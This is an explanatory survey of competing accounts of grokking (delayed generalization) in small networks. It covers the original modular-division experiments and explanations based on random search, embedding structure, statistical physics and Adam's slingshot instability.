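# Competing explanations of grokking from 2022 to 2025

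## What grokking is and what an explanation must account for

Grokking is delayed generalization. A neural network fits its training examples almost perfectly, keeps doing badly on unseen examples for a long time, and then improves sharply on them. Researchers at OpenAI first showed it at an ICLR workshop in 2021. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) describes it in full and includes a training run that most later work takes as its starting point.

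The task in that run was division modulo 97. Modular arithmetic wraps around like the hours on a clock, where 11 + 2 = 1. Dividing x by y modulo 97 means finding the number c from 0 to 96 for which c × y and x leave the same remainder after division by 97. So 1 divided by 2 is 49, because 49 × 2 = 98, which leaves a remainder of 1. There are 97 possible values for x and 96 for y, since y cannot be zero, which makes 9,312 equations. Power and colleagues trained a network on a random half of them and tested it on the rest. Training accuracy came close to perfect in fewer than 1,000 steps. Test accuracy stayed near chance, about one right answer in 97, until roughly step 100,000, and came close to perfect only towards step 1,000,000.

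The network was a tiny transformer, the design that large language models use. It had two layers and about 400,000 parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), not counting those that encode the symbols. That is about 86 parameters for every training equation, more than enough to memorize each answer separately. Each number was represented by an arbitrary symbol that gave no information about its digits or size, so the network could learn the properties of "12" only from the equations in which that symbol occurred. Power and colleagues compare the task to a Sudoku, where the player uses the entries already in a table to fill in the blanks. Memorizing an entry does not directly help with filling in a blank.

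Researchers discovered grokking by accidentally training for longer than planned. Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?* (2024) reports that a team member went on vacation and forgot to stop a run. MIT Technology Review's *Large language models can do jaw-dropping things. But nobody knows exactly why* (2024) reports that Yuri Burda and Harri Edwards left experiments running for days rather than hours. The name comes from the science-fiction author Robert Heinlein, who coined "grok" to mean understanding something so completely that the observer merges with it.

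### How a network trains

Training adjusts a network's parameters, also called weights, until its answers match a set of examples with known answers. Those examples are the training set. The test set consists of other examples that play no part in the adjustment, and accuracy on it measures generalization. (Power and colleagues call theirs a validation set.)

For each input, the network produces a score, called a logit, for every possible answer, so the division task has 97 logits. The network's answer is the one with the highest logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of them all. The cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, averaged over the examples. An example adds very little to the loss when the network is confident and right, and a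 lot when it is confident and wrong.

The loss can therefore fall while accuracy stays the same, because accuracy depends only on which logit is highest, while the loss also depends on the size of the lead. In a task with two possible answers, if the correct logit leads by 2, the loss is about 0.13. If both logits double, the lead is 4 and the loss drops to about 0.018, but accuracy is 100 percent in both cases. A network that already answers every training example correctly can keep lowering its loss just by making its logits larger, and in exact arithmetic the loss never reaches zero. Training can therefore keep changing the weights after accuracy is perfect, and much of the argument over grokking concerns what happens to them after that point.

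In ordinary training, the loss at first falls on both the training and test sets. Later the test loss starts to rise while the training loss keeps falling, a sign that the network is overfitting, or matching the particular training examples at the expense of new ones. Engineers usually stop training at this point. In the division run, the test loss began to rise at about step 100 and kept rising until about step 100,000. Stopping when it first rose would have cut off 99.99 percent of the run.

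The adjustment works by gradient descent. The gradient gives, for each parameter, how fast the loss would change if that parameter increased slightly. A training step moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and the learning rate sets how far. Most programs compute the gradient from a random batch of examples instead of the whole training set. An epoch is one full pass through that set. At the batch size of 512 that Power and colleagues normally used, a million steps on the division task are about 110,000 epochs.

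Their optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into steps, was Adam (Kingma and Ba, 2014), which gives each parameter its own step size. For each parameter, Adam keeps a running average of recent gradients and another of their squares. The step is the learning rate times the first average, divided by the square root of the second plus a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Any common scale in the gradients cancels out, so if they all become a thousand times smaller, the steps stay about the same size, as long as the constant remains small by comparison. This matters for grokking because gradients shrink once the network has fitted its training set, which greatly slows plain gradient descent but need not slow Adam.

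The weight norm is the square root of the sum of all squared parameters, a single number for how large the weights are. Weight decay pulls every parameter towards zero at each step. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, write the update as

θ ← (1 − λ)θ − α × gradient,

where θ stands for the parameters, λ for the rate of decay and α for the learning rate. Under plain gradient descent this has the same effect as adding to the loss a penalty proportional to the squared weight norm, and many texts treat the two as one thing. Loshchilov and Hutter showed that under Adam they differ. Adam divides the penalty's gradient by the same running average as everything else, so a parameter with a history of large gradients shrinks less than the others. Their variant, AdamW, keeps the shrinking apart from that division, and all weights shrink in the same proportion.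 Common software multiplies λ by the learning rate first. A "weight decay of 1" with a learning rate of 0.001, the usual setting of Power and colleagues, thus removes 0.1 percent of each weight per step.

Features are the quantities that a network's inner layers compute from the input and that its last layer combines into logits. In a network for photographs, a feature might respond to an edge or a patch of fur. For modular addition, a useful feature is a number's position on a circle. When Power and colleagues plotted the output weights of trained networks in two dimensions, they sometimes found the numbers arranged in a circle, more clearly in networks trained with weight decay.

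### What lengthens and shortens the delay

The grokking delay is the number of training steps between fitting the training data and generalizing. Its exact start and end points are a matter of convention. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measures it from the first epoch with 99 percent training accuracy to the first with 98 percent test accuracy, so a delay of zero means that the network generalized as soon as it fit the training data.

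Power and colleagues chose settings for the division run that would lengthen the delay before generalization. They used Adam without weight decay and allowed a million steps, whereas most of their other runs used AdamW with a weight decay of 1 and ended at 100,000 steps. The absence of weight decay in the division run matters because several later explanations attribute grokking mainly to weight decay.

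The delay between fitting the training set and generalizing grows sharply as the amount of training data falls. Power and colleagues measured this on S5, the group of all 120 ways of rearranging five objects, where the task is to say which rearrangement results from doing two in succession. With 25 to 30 percent of all possible pairs in the training set, each percentage point of data removed lengthened the median time to 99 percent test accuracy by 40 to 50 percent. Compounded over five points, from 30 percent down to 25, that makes the wait five to eight times as long. The time needed to fit the training set hardly changed, staying between 1,000 and 10,000 steps and tending to fall as the set shrank, so nearly all the extra time came after the network had fit the training set. With plenty of data, grokking does not occur, because training and test accuracy rise more or less together.

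On the same S5 task, Power and colleagues compared ways of training for up to 100,000 steps. Weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero, helped most. With it, the network needed less than half as much data as with most of the other changes they tried. Pulling the weights towards their starting values also helped, but less. They concluded that a preference for small weights explains only part of the benefit. Adding random noise to the gradients or weights helped too. The network generalized within the step limit only when the learning rate was within a range of about one order of magnitude.

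For some operations, training past memorization did not lead to generalization, at least within the training budget used. On x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, for example, the network memorized its training set but did not generalize, even with 95 percent of the table to learn from. Later work found delayed generalization outside arithmetic as well.

The team suspected that noise in training drives the network towards flat regions, where small changes to the weights barely alter the loss, and that solutions there generalize better. As a first check, they trained many networks on S5 until about half had generalized, then measured how sharply the loss rose around each one. Sharpness and test accuracy had a correlation of about −0.8. This fits their hypothesis, but it comes from one task and from networks at the end of training, and it doesn't show whether flatness causes generalization or only accompanies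 it.

### Five questions for every account

Explanations multiplied quickly after that. In 2024 Lauro Langosco of the University of Cambridge told MIT Technology Review that he did not think there was a consensus. This is partly because different mechanisms can produce similar learning curves, as Gning and Dohmatob (2026) point out in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*. Reproducing the delayed rise is therefore only weak evidence for an explanation, and a better test is how many of the surrounding facts it explains.

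Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022) pose three questions in *Towards Understanding Grokking*: how the networks generalize, why the time they need to do so grows without limit as the training set shrinks towards a critical size, and under what conditions the delay occurs. The suddenness of the improvement and the run without weight decay raise two more. The questions are listed below in the order used here.

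1. Why does the network generalize at all? The training data do not force it to. Power and colleagues replaced the answers to up to 3,000 training equations with wrong ones, and the network still reached 100 percent training accuracy every time, at about the same point in training. A network that can absorb thousands of arbitrary exceptions could also store the whole training set as a list. Something in the training procedure or in the network's design must favour a rule over the list.

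2. Why does it generalize late? If the rule is in some sense the better solution, an account has to say why the network does not find it first, and what keeps moving the weights once the training loss is close to its minimum. It should also say why the delay disappears under other settings.

3. Why does the change come abruptly? Some of the abruptness lies in the measurement. The division run looks like a sudden jump on the logarithmic time axis that Power and colleagues used, but counted in plain steps the climb, from about 100,000 to nearly 1,000,000, took far longer than the plateau before it. Accuracy also hides gradual progress, because a correct answer whose logit is catching up with its rivals counts as wrong until it overtakes them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that thresholds of this kind can manufacture apparent jumps, and recommends reporting continuous quantities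 such as the cross-entropy and the weight norm alongside accuracy. The threshold cannot be the whole story, though. In the division run the test loss, which has no threshold, got worse for most of the first 100,000 steps before it got better.

4. Why later with less data? In most learning problems a smaller training set means a worse final result. Here the final accuracy stays at 100 percent over a range of sizes and the price is time, which rises steeply. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, still listed the steepness of that rise among the unexplained puzzles, after offering a theory of why a critical size should exist.

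5. Why can it happen without weight decay? Varma and colleagues, whose theory relies on weight decay, concede that such runs leave it incomplete. Nor do the weights have to shrink by some other route: *When Data Falls Short* (2025) found grokking on modular addition and subtraction under Adam without weight decay while the weight norm kept growing. Still, the amount of decay matters a great deal. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) trained networks of only 12,000 parameters on addition modulo 10 and counted how many runs grokked. The share was 20 percent with no weight decay, 27 percent at 0.01, 90 percent at 0.1 and zero at 1.0. With just 100 possible sums in the table, the exact figures may not carry over to larger tasks, but Gning and Dohmatob derived the same two limits mathematically in a simple model of their own: grokking does not need weight decay, and too much of it can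 keep the model from ever reaching the target accuracy. An account that makes weight decay the cause needs a second force for the runs that have none, and an account that leaves it out has to explain why a moderate dose helps so much.

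## The first explanations in 2022: random search and slowly formed representations

Beren Millidge (2022), in the blog post *Grokking Grokking*, proposed that a network which has fitted its training data finds the general rule by accident. Millidge called the idea speculative and offered no experiments to support it.

The random search explanation starts from the zero-loss set, all the parameter settings that fit the training data perfectly. A network with too few parameters has no such settings. With more parameters, the settings form separate regions, and training ends in one near its starting point, which almost certainly generalizes badly. With many more parameters, the regions merge into a connected surface. Training can then keep moving along the surface after reaching it, because the random batches make the gradients noisy. Most of the surface generalizes badly, but if training continues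 long enough, the network reaches a region that also fits the unseen examples, and test accuracy jumps.

On this view, the grokking delay is the time the search takes. Weight decay shortens it if general solutions tend to have small weights, because a pull towards zero then narrows the area to search. That would also explain why Power and colleagues found that a pull towards zero helped more than a pull towards the starting values. *A Survey on Grokking* (Bertolotti and Cazzola, 2026) describes a later version that also covers the effect of data. In this version, each added training example removes part of the zero-loss set but none of the part that generalizes, which leaves less to search.

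A random walk can leave a good region as easily as it enters one, yet networks that have grokked rarely lose the rule. Millidge conceded in *Addendum to Grokking Grokking* (2023) that the first post had not explained this, and gave two reasons why the walk might favour good regions. First, noise pushes the network off the surface and the next steps bring it back. Where the loss is steep, the network returns further from where it started, so on average it drifts towards flatter regions and stays there. Second, flat regions take up far more volume. Both reasons depend on flat regions generalizing better, for which Power and colleagues had only correlational evidence.

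Networks can also grok without batch noise, which is a difficulty for the random search explanation. Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, trained a small network on addition modulo 67. They removed batch noise by using the whole training set at every step, and the network still grokked. However, they used weight decay, so something other than noise could have moved the weights.

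### A test on sparse parity

The main evidence against random search comes from sparse parity, a task where random search seems especially plausible. The input is a string of n random bits, and the answer depends on whether the number of 1s among k particular bits is odd or even. The network has to discover which k bits matter. A rule that uses only two of three relevant bits does no better than chance, so accuracy doesn't show whether the network is getting closer. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained many kinds of network on this task and usually saw error stay flat for a long time before falling rapidly. They then checked whether the networks were searching at random, or "stumbling in the dark", during the flat stretch.

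The training times were too short for a blind search through all subsets of the input bits. With 30 bits there are about a billion subsets, but only 4,060 have three members. Nothing in the networks' design favours small subsets, yet on small problems the training time grew only as a power of the number of bits, n, with an exponent that depended on the subset size, k. On larger problems the exponent was higher, which would not happen if the networks were trying subsets of the right size at random.

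The spread of training times also didn't fit random search. A random search is most likely to succeed on its first guess, so some runs should finish very early, but in a million runs Barak and colleagues found none that finished in far fewer steps than the median. When they restarted training from the same initial weights with different random batches, the times were close together, which suggests that the initial weights largely determined the training time. Under random search, a wider network should also succeed sooner because it has more neurons that might find the answer, but on a 40-bit problem the time stopped falling once the network was wide enough.

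Training instead slowly amplifies the weights on the relevant bits. In a single neuron that starts with equal weights on all bits, the gradient averaged over all inputs is slightly larger for the relevant bits, so each step strengthens their weights a little more. Accuracy stays at chance until those weights dominate. Barak and colleagues tracked this with a progress measure, a quantity that changes steadily while accuracy still looks flat. Theirs was the largest change in any single weight since the start of training, and it grew throughout the flat period. Later work found progress measures for modular addition too. Barak and colleagues also proved that a simplified network trained without noise spends nearly all its time at an error of 49 percent or more and then solves the task quickly, so a plateau can end suddenly without chance playing a role.

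The parity experiments remove the main reason for believing in random search, which was that nothing seemed to be happening during the plateau. They don't quite contradict the idea, although Bertolotti and Cazzola take them to. The main experiments drew fresh examples at every step, so the networks had no fixed training set to memorize and never wandered among solutions with zero training loss. Barak and colleagues did see grokking when they used a small fixed training set and weight decay, but the million runs didn't use that setup. After a network has fitted its data, the gradient that drives the amplification is close to zero, and the parity experiments don't show what replaces it.

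### Why addition puts numbers on a line

Two months before the parity paper, Liu and colleagues had proposed that slow progress could occur in the embeddings, the lists of numbers a network uses to represent input symbols. Embeddings start out random and change during training. Liu and colleagues argued that the network generalizes once its embeddings have taken on a structure that suits the task.

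Their toy model learns ordinary addition. It adds the embeddings of the two inputs and passes the sum to a decoder, a small network that turns it into an answer. For 1 + 3, the decoder receives E₁ + E₃, where E₁ is the embedding of 1 and E₃ is the embedding of 3. If the training set contains both 0 + 4 and 1 + 3, the decoder must give 4 for both. If it never gives the same answer for two different sums of embeddings, then E₀ + E₄ = E₁ + E₃. The four embeddings are therefore the corners of a parallelogram, and the step from E₀ to E₁ equals the step from E₃ to E₄.

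A few such pairs settle the whole arrangement. For the numbers 0 to 5:

| Total | Sums in the training set | Steps that must be equal |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 + 4 and 1 + 3 | 0→1 and 3→4 |
| 6 | 1 + 5 and 2 + 4 | 1→2 and 4→5 |
| 2 | 0 + 2 and 1 + 1 | 0→1 and 1→2 |
| 6 | 2 + 4 and 3 + 3 | 2→3 and 3→4 |

Together the four rows make all five steps equal, so the numbers lie evenly spaced on a line. Seven of the 21 possible sums are enough to produce this spacing. (Liu and colleagues count eight, but 2 + 4 occurs twice in their list.) The network can then answer sums it has never seen. If it learns one example with the total 5, such as 0 + 5, it will also get 2 + 3 right, because the two pairs of embeddings add up to the same point.

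This implies a critical amount of training data. Each parallelogram gives an equation that the embeddings must satisfy. Enough equations leave only the line's position and step size free, but with too few, the embeddings can fit every training example without lining up. For the numbers 0 to 9, Liu and colleagues calculated that a random training set becomes likely to force the embeddings onto a line once it contains about 40 percent of the table, or 22 of 55 sums. In their experiments, the embeddings began to line up within 10,000 training steps at about the same fraction. For the rearrangements of three objects, the threshold was about half the table.

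To predict the time needed, they replaced the real training loss with an effective loss, which ignores the decoder and depends only on the embeddings:

effective loss = average of |Eᵢ + Eⱼ − Eₘ − Eₙ|² ÷ sum of all |Eₖ|².

The average runs over every parallelogram that the training set implies, so the loss is zero when all of them are exact. It is divided by the total size of the embeddings, so shrinking them all does not lower the loss. Under gradient descent on this loss, each departure from the line decays exponentially at its own rate, and the slowest rate determines how long the structure takes to form. Halving this rate doubles the time. The rate falls as the training set shrinks and reaches zero at the critical size, which explains why grokking comes later with less data. The predicted times matched real training in trend but not in exact numbers.

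### Four outcomes of training

The delay depends on how quickly the decoder learns relative to the embeddings. A fast decoder can fit the training examples while the embeddings are still disordered. Liu and colleagues varied the decoder's learning rate and weight decay and sorted the runs by when accuracy passed 90 percent, with a limit of 100,000 steps.

| Phase | Training accuracy above 90% | Test accuracy above 90% | Where it occurs |
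|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | yes | yes, less than 1,000 steps later | embeddings learn faster than the decoder, but not by too much |
| Grokking | yes | yes, 1,000 steps later or more | between comprehension and memorization |
| Memorization | yes | no | fast decoder with little weight decay |
| Confusion | no | no | fast decoder with strong weight decay |

In this scheme, grokking results from badly chosen settings. Liu and colleagues found similar behavior in a small transformer that learned addition modulo 53. After 1,000 steps, it had perfect training accuracy, about 10 percent test accuracy and no visible order in its embeddings. By step 20,000, test accuracy was perfect and the embeddings formed a circle, the counterpart of a line when numbers wrap around. Strong dropout, which switches off random parts of the decoder during training, removed the delay, and the model generalized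 in under 1,000 steps.

The account explains the effect of the amount of data better than it explains what drives the change. Its central argument depends on a decoder that never gives the same answer for two different inputs, but a decoder that has memorized the table does give the same answer for different inputs. Once the decoder has memorized the table, the training loss no longer forces the parallelograms to close. The effective loss includes a pull towards order, but the account doesn't explain where that pull comes from. The toy model also has addition built in, which is a large part of the rule it is meant to discover.

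Ordered embeddings do not guarantee generalization either. Pearce and colleagues trained a small network without weight decay that began to generalize and then switched to memorizing, even though it had periodic embeddings of the kind a circle produces. They also point to networks that solve modular addition with less circular embeddings, so they consider the structure neither sufficient nor necessary for generalization. The first result is less surprising given how the embeddings add. On a line, 1 + 3 and 2 + 2 give the same point, but on a circle the two sums are vectors that point the same way and differ in length, and a decoder can use that difference to store separate answers.

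### Noise and barriers in statistical physics

*Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel, 2023) brought chance back into the discussion by comparing grokking to vapour turning into water. In a first-order transition like this, two distinct states become equally favourable at some point, and droplets of the new state appear within the old.

In their main experiment, Rubin and colleagues trained 200 networks, each with 700 hidden neurons, on a function that depends on a single direction in a 150-dimensional input space. The function has a simple linear part and a harder cubic part. They added random noise to the gradients and trained until the networks' statistics settled. At high noise, the overlap between each neuron's weights and the relevant direction fluctuated around zero. When they lowered the noise past a threshold, some neurons,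 the droplets, jumped to almost full overlap, and the networks began to learn the cubic part. Lowering the noise has much the same effect as adding data.

The theory predicts the sharp change well, but it describes where training ends up, not how long it takes. The transition occurs as the amount of data, the noise or the width of the network changes, not as training continues. Rubin and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation also uses an approximation that removes the gap between training and test performance. They checked separately that the same feature learning occurs with finite data, where the gap exists.

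Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, disputed the comparison to a first-order transition. For small transformers on arithmetic modulo 67, they used sampling to estimate how much of parameter space corresponds to each combination of training loss and test accuracy. A first-order transition should produce a barrier, a sparsely populated zone between memorizing and generalizing, and they found none. They instead compared grokking to the relaxation of glass. In their account, fast fitting freezes the network into a disordered state, as fast cooling does to a liquid, and the network then relaxes slowly. At a given training loss, most of the volume belonged to parameter settings that generalize better than those ordinary training had reached, which supports Millidge's argument from volume. With an optimizer they built on the same sampling method,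 networks generalized about as fast as with AdamW and showed almost no grokking delay. However, measuring only loss and accuracy could miss a barrier along another direction, and Rubin and colleagues had measured a different quantity, the alignment of single neurons.

The most recent version is also the closest to the original idea. Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, studied three-layer networks that can compute only linear functions. In these networks, a penalty on large weights affects weak features the most. It pushes a new feature back to zero unless the feature is strong enough for the gain in fit to outweigh the penalty. Noise has to carry the network over that barrier. In Millidge's explanation, noise moves the network among solutions with equal loss, and the gaps between separate regions of these solutions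 are too wide for it to cross.

Ersoy and Wiesner trained a network on a task with two features. From a random start, it learned both in about 10 epochs. When they started it in a state with only one feature, it stayed there for about 5,500 epochs and then escaped abruptly. From a state with neither feature, it needed more than 10,000 epochs. Physics predicts that the logarithm of the waiting time grows in proportion to the batch size divided by the learning rate. When they varied the learning rate at a fixed batch size, the results fitted a straight line almost perfectly (R² = 0.991).

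So noise can produce long delays that end suddenly. It is much less certain that it does so in ordinary grokking, because here the researchers put the network into the trap, and a random start avoided it. A linear network also can't memorize this task. In a run with 25 training examples, test error fell sharply after about 1,500 epochs, but training error had also been on a plateau and fell at the same moment, unlike in standard grokking. The prediction that larger batches lengthen the delay also conflicts with an earlier result from the toy addition model, where Liu and colleagues found that with a slow decoder, large batches led to comprehension and small ones to grokking. And if escapes are random, a few runs should escape early, but Barak and colleagues looked for this pattern on parities and did not find it.

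*The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) keeps the idea that a network moves across the zero-loss set after memorizing, but attributes this movement to weight decay rather than a random walk. In its account, the network takes the steepest available route to a smaller weight norm.

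## Instability in the Adam optimizer: the slingshot account of June 2022

The accounts based on random search and on slowly formed embeddings do not explain what keeps changing a network's weights once its training loss is close to zero, if there is no weight decay. In June 2022, Thilak, Littwin and colleagues at Apple proposed in *The Slingshot Mechanism* that the optimizer does. They found that Adam becomes unstable long after a network has fitted its training data. The instability moves the weights a long way, training settles down, and later the cycle repeats. They called each cycle a slingshot and reported that, without weight decay, grokking almost always began together with slingshots.

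### The cycle

The main experiment closely follows Power and colleagues' division experiment, using a similar transformer and Adam with a learning rate of 0.001 and no weight decay. Training accuracy was high around step 300, but test accuracy began to improve only after step 100,000.

Besides loss and accuracy, Thilak and colleagues recorded the norm of the last layer and how much the features changed at each step. Those two measurements revealed a repeating sequence:

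1. The network classifies all training examples correctly.
2. The last-layer weights grow fast. The training loss stays low and the features hardly change.
3. The growth stops abruptly. The network gets some training examples wrong again, and the training loss spikes.
4. The norm of the last layer levels off, the training loss fluctuates wildly and the features change. Test accuracy often jumps at about this time.
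5. The loss settles and the last layer starts growing again.

Some growth in step 2 is expected, since larger logits keep lowering the cross-entropy loss even after every training answer is right. But theory for linear classifiers under gradient descent predicts growth that keeps slowing down, with no cycles. Scaling up the logits alone also doesn't correct wrong answers on the test set. For that, either the features have to change or the last layer has to combine them differently, and in these runs the features changed mainly after a spike.

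On addition, multiplication and division, the angle between the current and initial weights of the layers below the last one also grew in runs with slingshots, but stayed small in runs without them.

### Where slingshots occur

Thilak and colleagues saw slingshots with Adam, AdamW and RMSProp, which, unlike Adam, doesn't average the gradients themselves. They saw none with Adagrad or with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the basic method of training on random batches. On division, they trained the network using SGD with momentum for 1.5 million steps, three times as many as with Adam, at learning rates of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. The network showed neither slingshots nor generalization.

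The difference probably comes from how the optimizers scale their steps. Adam, AdamW and RMSProp divide their steps by the size of recent gradients, so the steps can stay large when gradients shrink. Adagrad divides by a total over the whole run, which never falls, and SGD doesn't divide at all.

To see whether slingshots depend on arithmetic tasks, the team tested networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes with 50,000 training images. Some tests used only 200 or 1,000 images, too few for useful generalization, because their purpose was to see whether the cycle occurred. A vision transformer trained on 1,000 images went through five clear cycles. On 200 images, a convolutional network, a fully connected network and even a six-layer linear network each went through several cycles.

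"The Slingshot Mechanism" tested the link between slingshots and generalization in larger vision transformers, trained on 10,000 to 50,000 images at three learning rates. The best test accuracy usually came after slingshots began, but with some settings it came before the first one. This is weaker evidence than the arithmetic runs, because a network that improves slowly will reach its best accuracy late whether or not slingshots help.

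### Why a small epsilon makes Adam unstable

Thilak and colleagues suspected curvature, which measures how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the weights move. They supported the idea with a calculation on a quadratic loss. With a single weight x, the loss is ½ax², where a is the curvature. The minimum is at zero and the gradient is ax. Gradient descent with learning rate μ gives

x ← x − μax = (1 − μa)x.

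The weight gets closer to zero at every step if the factor in brackets lies between −1 and 1, which requires a < 2/μ. Above that limit, each step overshoots the minimum and leaves the weight further away than before.

For the adaptive optimizer, they used a simplified step without running averages. It divides the gradient by its own size plus epsilon (ε), the tiny constant in Adam's denominator:

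x ← x − μax ÷ (|ax| + ε) = (1 − μa ÷ (|ax| + ε))x.

The subtracted fraction is largest near the minimum, where it approaches μa/ε as |ax| approaches zero. The weight is therefore sure to approach zero from every starting point only if a < 2ε/μ. With many weights, a is the curvature in the steepest direction.

| Step | Limit on curvature | Value at learning rate 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 2/μ | 2,000 |
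| Adaptive, ε = 0.00000001 (the usual setting) | 2ε/μ | 0.00002 |
| Adaptive, ε = 0.00001 | 2ε/μ | 0.02 |

At Adam's usual epsilon, the curvature limit for stable training is a hundred million times lower than for gradient descent. This hardly matters while gradients are large. But once the network has fitted its data and the gradients are tiny, Adam can multiply them by up to μ/ε, or 100,000, so training can settle only where the loss is almost flat. Raising epsilon to 0.00001 cuts the largest possible multiplier to 100. The network can then settle where the curvature is a thousand times higher, so the spikes should disappear.

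Real Adam also averages its gradients, which raises the limit on curvature. *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability* (2022) puts this limit at 38/μ for the common averaging setting, with curvature measured after dividing by Adam's denominators. When gradients have almost vanished, those denominators shrink to about ε, so the limit on ordinary curvature becomes 38ε/μ, or 0.00038 at the usual settings. This is 19 times the limit without averaging, but it is still proportional to ε.

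The calculation shows why training may fail to settle, but it doesn't explain the size of the spikes. On the quadratic, the simplified step is never longer than the learning rate, so a weight that overshoots moves back and forth across the minimum at a distance of at most 0.0005. Thilak and colleagues measured curvature along the direction of each update and found that it peaked briefly whenever the last layer stopped growing. That fits their hypothesis, but the peak could equally be a by-product of the spike. They conceded that they had no satisfactory theory of the slingshot and did not know why the growth stops.

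Adam's running averages of the gradient and its square suggest a more concrete reason for a sudden large step. The blog post *the slingshot helps with learning* explains the mechanism for networks trained with weight decay, most fully for hinge loss. This loss is exactly zero once every answer is right by a fixed margin, so the gradient vanishes and both averages decay towards zero while weight decay keeps shrinking the weights. Eventually the weights are too small to fit the data, and the gradient returns. At Adam's default settings, the average of gradients immediately rises to 10 percent of the new gradient, but the square root of the average of squares rises to only about 3 percent. Adam divides the first by the second, so all affected weights move at once by about three times the learning rate. Without weight decay, the gradient must return for another reason, which *Grokking or Glitching?*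 (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) traces to rounding errors in the computation of the loss.

### The epsilon experiment

Thilak and colleagues tested their prediction by varying only epsilon on the division task. Smaller values produced more slingshots and earlier grokking. At 0.00001 there were no slingshots, and the network had not generalized after 500,000 steps. Every run that grokked had slingshots. Other arithmetic operations gave a similar pattern. Liu, Cao and colleagues later confirmed the effect on the spikes, which became rarer at 0.000001 and vanished at 0.00001.

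Slingshots don't always vanish at the same value. On an artificial task with eight classes, where only three of 128 input dimensions carried information, a fully connected network still had slingshots at 0.00001 and reached its best test accuracy at that value.

These results make it hard to dispute that slingshots exist. Liu, Cao and colleagues found spikes in all 20 of their CIFAR-10 runs with four kinds of network, but none with a fifth kind, ResNet18. The results also support the claim that slingshots accompany grokking when there is no weight decay. Thilak and colleagues found slingshots and generalization together on 18 further combinations of operation and training-set size. In the division runs of Liu, Cao and colleagues, test accuracy jumped with each spike until it reached 100 percent after 500,000 training steps. This second claim needs to be limited to adaptive optimizers and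 cross-entropy, because later researchers also produced grokking with plain gradient descent.

### Early oscillations as a predictor

If instability and generalization go together, oscillations early in training might predict which networks will generalize. Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues tested this idea in *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens* (2023) as a way to avoid long runs that never generalize. They trained two-layer transformers on modular arithmetic with many combinations of learning rate and weight decay. In a typical successful run on half the addition table, the network memorized its training set within 300 steps and generalized at about step 7,000.

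For each combination, they took the training loss over the first 400 steps, filtered out its slow trend and measured the energy of the remaining oscillations. Heat maps of this energy and of test accuracy after 10,000 steps looked alike, so the first 4 percent of a run gave some indication of its final test accuracy.

The prediction is less specific than the paper's title suggests. Notsawo and colleagues counted every network that generalized as grokking, however short the delay, so their signal predicts generalization, whether or not it is delayed. High learning rates also increased the oscillations without leading to generalization. The first 400 steps include the period when the network is still memorizing, whereas slingshots begin after it has finished. The early oscillations resemble slingshots, but the comparison of heat maps doesn't show that they have the same cause.

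Notsawo and colleagues also examined the loss along straight lines between the weights during training and the weights after generalization. They found two minima of the training loss, only one of which had a low test loss. They think the network memorizes in the minimum with the higher test loss and groks when it escapes, with slingshots marking obstacles on the way. The direction of the weights changed little from step to step except at slingshots, which fits this interpretation. But each plot shows only one line through a space of about 400,000 dimensions, and the network may have gone around a barrier on that line. Notsawo and colleagues also urge caution in reading such plots.

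### Whether slingshots cause grokking

Changing epsilon removed both slingshots and grokking, but this doesn't settle whether slingshots cause grokking, because epsilon also controls how fast the network moves when gradients are tiny. In the simplified step, a gradient of 0.00000001 moves a weight by half the learning rate if epsilon has the same value, but by only about a thousandth of the learning rate if epsilon is 0.00001. The network that failed to generalize in 500,000 steps may therefore have been moving too slowly. SGD's failure on division is inconclusive for the same reason, since its steps also shrink with the gradients.

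*The slingshot helps with learning* reports a more direct test on 100 small networks trained on sparse parity, with three relevant bits out of 40. The median change in the logarithm of the test loss was −0.44 across a slingshot and −0.04 across an equally long stretch without one, so slingshots seemed to help. But jumps of the same length in random directions gave a median of −0.37, which was not significantly different from the slingshot result, so much of the benefit may come from a large jump of any kind. In another run, resetting Adam's averages before each slingshot softened the spikes and left the network with a higher test loss. All this evidence comes from networks with weight decay. An attempt to produce slingshots without it failed, so the test doesn't cover the runs that most need an explanation.

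Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, removed the spikes without raising epsilon, by correcting the rounding in the loss. On addition modulo 31 with weight decay, the networks then grokked faster with all five random seeds. On a² + b² modulo 97 without weight decay, a spike in the standard version cut test accuracy from 61 to 23 percent, while the corrected version reached 85 percent. The correction also restores gradients that rounding had deleted, so removing the spikes is not its only effect. Still, these networks generalized better without slingshots, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that slingshots drive grokking in general.

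Experience with optimizer settings also supports the account, though Kaarel and Dmitry disagree about the slingshot's role in *Grokking, memorization, and generalization*. Dmitry favours it as the reason generalization can come so late, because in modular-addition experiments Adam and fairly high learning rates shifted networks from memorizing to generalizing and didn't just speed up training. Kaarel suspects that most late generalization happens because general solutions need smaller weights, whatever the optimizer. The learning-rate observation is weak evidence for slingshots in particular, because Liu, Cao and colleagues found that lower rates made slingshots more likely, even though the limit 2ε/μ implies more instability at higher rates.

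Grokking doesn't require slingshots when something else restrains the weights. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) describes one-layer transformers that grokked without slingshots. It suggests that slingshots matter only without weight decay or a similar restraint, and that they may then play the same role. Thilak and colleagues had made a similar point in their appendix. As they raised weight decay from 0 to 1, the slingshots and the grokking delay both disappeared and the network quickly reached high test accuracy, though training remained somewhat unstable.

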